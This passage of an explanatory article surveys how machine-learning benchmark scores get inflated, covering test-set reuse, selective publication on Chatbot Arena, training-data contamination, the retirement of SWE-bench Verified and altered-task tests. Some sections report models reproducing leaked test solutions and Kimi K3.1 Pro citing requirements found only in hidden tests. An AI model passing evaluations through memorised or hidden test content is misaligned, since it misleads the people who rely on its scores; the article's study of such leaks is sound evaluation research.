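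The other 86 competitions used different measures and showed a similar pattern, although error bars couldn't be calculated from the data. A Kaggle competition also has a deadline, whereas a field may reuse a benchmark for a decade.

### Why reuse did so little damage

Besides the possibility that developers in effect follow the Ladder, researchers have proposed reasons that lie in the models and in the tasks.

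Mania and colleagues attribute much of the effect to models failing on the same images. When two models are equally accurate, luck can separate their test scores only through images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, shared mistakes reduce the typical difference due to luck from about 0.28 percentage points to 0.17. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model therefore benefits less from luck.

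Some images are easy or hard for nearly every network. All 66 models in the comparison were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. By accounting for the similarity between pairs of models, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for at least four times as many models as they could without it. That calculation covers only models fixed in advance, but they also found high similarity among models from an automated search that used earlier results to choose later designs. Twenty random designs from that search averaged 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent.

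The number of possible answers matters too, since a wrong guess reveals far less with 1,000 classes than on a yes/no question. In the bound that Feldman and colleagues proved, if k is small relative to the size of the test set, k submissions can raise the score above chance by at most the order of

√( k·log n / (n·m) )

for n examples and m classes.

Their attack on ImageNet shows that this protection weakens when the attacker can narrow down the answers. They started with a model that was right on 75.1% of the images and used its confidence in each class as a guide. After 5,200 submissions, accuracy had risen by only 0.42 points. The gain grew to 1.44 points when they concentrated on the 10,000 images where the model was least confident, and to 3.0 points when they also limited the choice to the model's two most likely answers for each image.

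Having many classes can't be the whole explanation, though. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure mainly for yes/no predictions, and they also showed little sign of overfitting.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Nobody recorded how often the developers of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models had consulted the test sets. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, instead broke the rule deliberately and measured the effect. They studied hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Each run of their experiment had four steps:

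1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from a pool of examples.
2. Train 30 versions of one network, each with randomly chosen settings.
3. Pick the version with the best validation score, and separately the version with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two winners.

They did 30 runs for each of eight networks on each of five benchmarks, which required training 36,000 models. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset called MNIST-1D and three language tasks.

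Choosing a version of the network on the test set inflated the score by a statistically significant amount in all 40 combinations of network and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 the average gain was only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the network. It was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D and 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. These gains were mostly smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs the score did not gain, nearly always because the same version had won on both sets.

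Fregonara and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues. The versions chosen on the test set did no better there than those chosen on the validation set, apart from noise, so their original advantage was specific to the original test examples.

The rankings barely changed. The eight networks kept the same order on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. The best network was always the same. Rankings are only this stable if every network is tuned in the same way. On MRPC, the language model RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, beating the 86.2% that its rival DeBERTa scored when tuned on validation data. DeBERTa won when both were tuned the same way. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to disclose test-set tuning, which would at least make such mismatches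 visible.

The experiment tested a mild form of reuse. The 30 candidates didn't depend on earlier scores, so only the final choice was adaptive. When only the final choice is adaptive, the possible error grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Repeating the experiment with 100 candidates for one network gave similar results. Developers who revise their models after each score could overfit more, and so could a field that builds on published winners for years.

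### Rankings and scores

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. A score of 83% on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs, even ones that researchers collected in nearly the same way. But if one model beats another on ImageNet, it usually does so on other data too.

*ImageNot* (2024) provides a more demanding test. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size but deliberately differs in other ways, and consists of noisy images from the web. Recht and colleagues had tested finished models, but here researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. A design that had succeeded only because it suited ImageNet's particular images should have ranked lower.

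Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is accurate enough for a given job, which depends on its score. Rank also means little when models are nearly tied. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes of rank on Kaggle because many teams with almost equal scores will change places by chance, even when nobody has overfitted.

Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models. ImageNet researchers generally trained their models on the same images, but language-model developers choose their own training data, and outsiders rarely know what it contains. A weaker model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are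 meant to measure similar skills. They propose giving every model the same additional training on a benchmark's task before scoring it.

Many language-model benchmarks combine results from many different tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, in which the outcome can depend on who else is running. Adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this kind can change the order of the strongest ones.

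## Language models: leaked test questions and tuning to benchmarks

Most of the reassuring evidence about reuse comes from image recognition and Kaggle. Language-model scores can be inflated in three ways besides reuse. Developers train on text from the web, which includes many published benchmarks. They can also test several versions of a model in private, or train on practice material that resembles a benchmark.

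| Route | What the developer does | Does the gain carry over to new questions of the same kind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive reuse | Revises the model in response to earlier scores | No |
| Selective publication | Tests several variants privately and publishes only the best score | Only as far as the variants really differ |
| Benchmark-targeted tuning | Trains on material made to resemble the benchmark | Often, but perhaps not to other tasks |
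| Contamination | Trains on the test questions or answers, knowingly or not | Little or not at all |

Evidence that adaptive reuse does little damage doesn't rule out the other three. A score on 10,000 yes/no questions gives at most about 13 bits of information about the answers, whereas a leaked answer key contains all 10,000 answers. The proposed reasons for the mild results, such as developers ignoring small improvements, concern what developers can learn from scores, so they don't limit what a model can memorize from its training data.

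Even a fresh test set can fail to reveal tuning to a benchmark. If practice material raises a model's true accuracy on one style of question, the model will also do well on new questions in that style, so there is no adaptivity gap. Kaggle's private scores wouldn't reveal the tuning either, because both halves of a test set come from the same source. The score is misleading only if people take it as a sign of broader ability.

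### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard built on votes. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

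A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and an 11-point lead to winning 51.6%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena without having to publish all the scores. They counted 10 private variants tested by Google and 27 by Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

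Each variant's measured score is its true score plus noise from the limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. Even if all the variants are identical, the higher of two scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true score. The average excess is about 1.5 standard errors for ten variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. It grows slowly with the number of variants, as it does for any set of models fixed in advance.

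To show the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. A developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from that noise.

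The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report conflicting figures, about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points for ten in a summary. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a benefit of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

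LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from visitors actually preferring the chosen variant. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that visitors like most may not be the best for other purposes.

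Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that enters its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replies that any developer could do so under a policy it published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

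Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning a model to a benchmark. They trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. As LMArena notes, ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different.

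### Copies of a test set in the training data

The effect of contamination is hard to measure in commercial models because their training data is usually secret. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) therefore contaminated models on purpose. They took the test set of the MATH benchmark, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and trained language models from scratch on web text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of it. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training).

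Models trained on text containing up to ten copies of the test solved barely more problems than models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

The models had memorized the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell to nearly zero, as it was for models that had not been trained on the test questions.

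Cross-entropy was a more sensitive measure of contamination. It is low when a model assigns a high probability to the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues used the results of clean models of different sizes to estimate the lowest cross-entropy that unlimited training on clean text could reach. Almost all the contaminated models had lower values than this estimate, including most of those trained with a single copy. A leak can therefore be clearly detectable even when the model produces few correct answers.

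Further training on fresh text after the leak reduced its effect. Having the model choose words at random according to their probabilities, rather than always choosing the most likely word, also reduced it. This cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because a single wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution.

The threshold of about 100 copies may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But commercial models train on much more text, and 100 copies of MATH would make up only about 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens. The small models in the experiment also had almost no real ability to solve the problems. A more capable model might need to remember only the parts of a solution that it couldn't work out.

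### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found signs of such partial memories in SWE-bench Verified, which had become the standard test of AI coding. OpenAI had released the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers checked its 500 tasks. Each task comes from a real problem report in an open-source Python project, and the original fix is public. The model must change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

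In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: leaked solutions and faulty tests.

To look for leaks, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model the description, original fix and tests for each task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks, or how much the leaks had raised scores.

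GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and one of them is an example of how a leak can help. Its hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that a later version of the software might have added this parameter.

Faulty tests are a separate problem, and they mostly lower scores. OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For instance, some tests rejected correct code because it didn't use a particular function name, and others checked for features that weren't in the task description. The 59.4% applies to these difficult tasks, not to the whole benchmark.

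If no model could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. Small improvements this close to the limit are hard to interpret, because they could come from memorized requirements that a model had no way to infer.

The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since leaks can make competitors look better. But OpenAI's own model was one of the three that reproduced leaked material.

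OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder leaks. Leading scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. If the estimate is right, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates this audit to July 2026 and criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, which prevents outsiders from recalculating scores on the sound tasks alone.

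### Test questions that models write out

OpenAI's investigator had to coax the leaked material out of the models, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some models write out test questions without being asked. The researchers studied four base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but not yet tuned to be assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models often go on to write more questions in the same format.

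An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any answer options and the reference answer with none of that text in the prompt. The output had to match the original in everything but capitalization and spacing.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA.

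Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first to last. But the adjusted average also removes credit for items the model could have solved anyway, so it doesn't estimate what a model would score without leaks. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the problems it didn't reproduce make up only 19.9% of the test. It therefore solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the remaining problems were clean, its score without leaks would be closer to 86% than to 17%.

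They may not be clean, though, since the method only catches items that a model reproduces exactly. HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, probably because the two have different reference solutions. The adjusted average therefore still counts ERNIE's correct answers to HumanEval+ problems that were almost certainly in its training data. The reversal is strong evidence that ERNIE's training included more test material, but weak evidence that it is the least capable of the four.

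### Altered tasks and hidden rules

Researchers can also change familiar tasks and see whether scores drop. Hugh Zhang and colleagues set the precedent for such tests with GSM1k (2024), writing new problems to match GSM8K and checking whether accuracy fell.

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which applies the idea to coding. It is based on DeepSWE, which the research group Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code in 89 of them, sometimes only slightly, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues tested models on both versions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

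Qin and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models are overfitting to particular benchmarks. But the altered tasks may just be harder, as the new ImageNet images were, because an extra requirement gives a model one more way to fail. The two models also lost similar amounts, which harder tasks alone could produce. The 2.5-point difference between their drops could easily be due to chance, given 89 tasks and only two attempts at each altered one. Scores from human programmers, or from a model that predates DeepSWE, would help to show how much of the drops comes from harder tasks and how much from the models' familiarity with the original ones.

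The researchers also found a result that difficulty can't explain. In 9 of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro referred to requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying each voice's range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden tests check. Not every case is necessarily a leak, because an automatic judge produced the counts and a capable model can sometimes guess a conventional requirement.

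### Private tests and open problems

If leaked questions were the main cause of high scores, benchmarks with private test questions should remain useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign of this in a study of 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models have reached nearly the same score, close to the highest that seems possible. Their index compares the top score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, where SE is the standard error of the difference:

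saturation = exp( −((s₁ − s₅)/SE)² )

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, the study's threshold for a high value. Public and private benchmarks had similar values, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

Saturation is also different from inflation. Scores can converge because the leading models have mastered the task, or because they are all tuned to the same style of question, which doesn't require access to the private test. The index also makes it easy for a benchmark to count as saturated. To keep very large test sets from dominating the results, its formula uses √n in place of the number of questions, n. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 90% are about five standard errors apart, yet the index would be 0.78.

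Solving an open mathematical problem can be stronger evidence that a model does more than recall answers, because no training set contains a proof that nobody has found. A new proof shows that the model that found it has real ability, but it doesn't show how much of any model's benchmark score is inflated.
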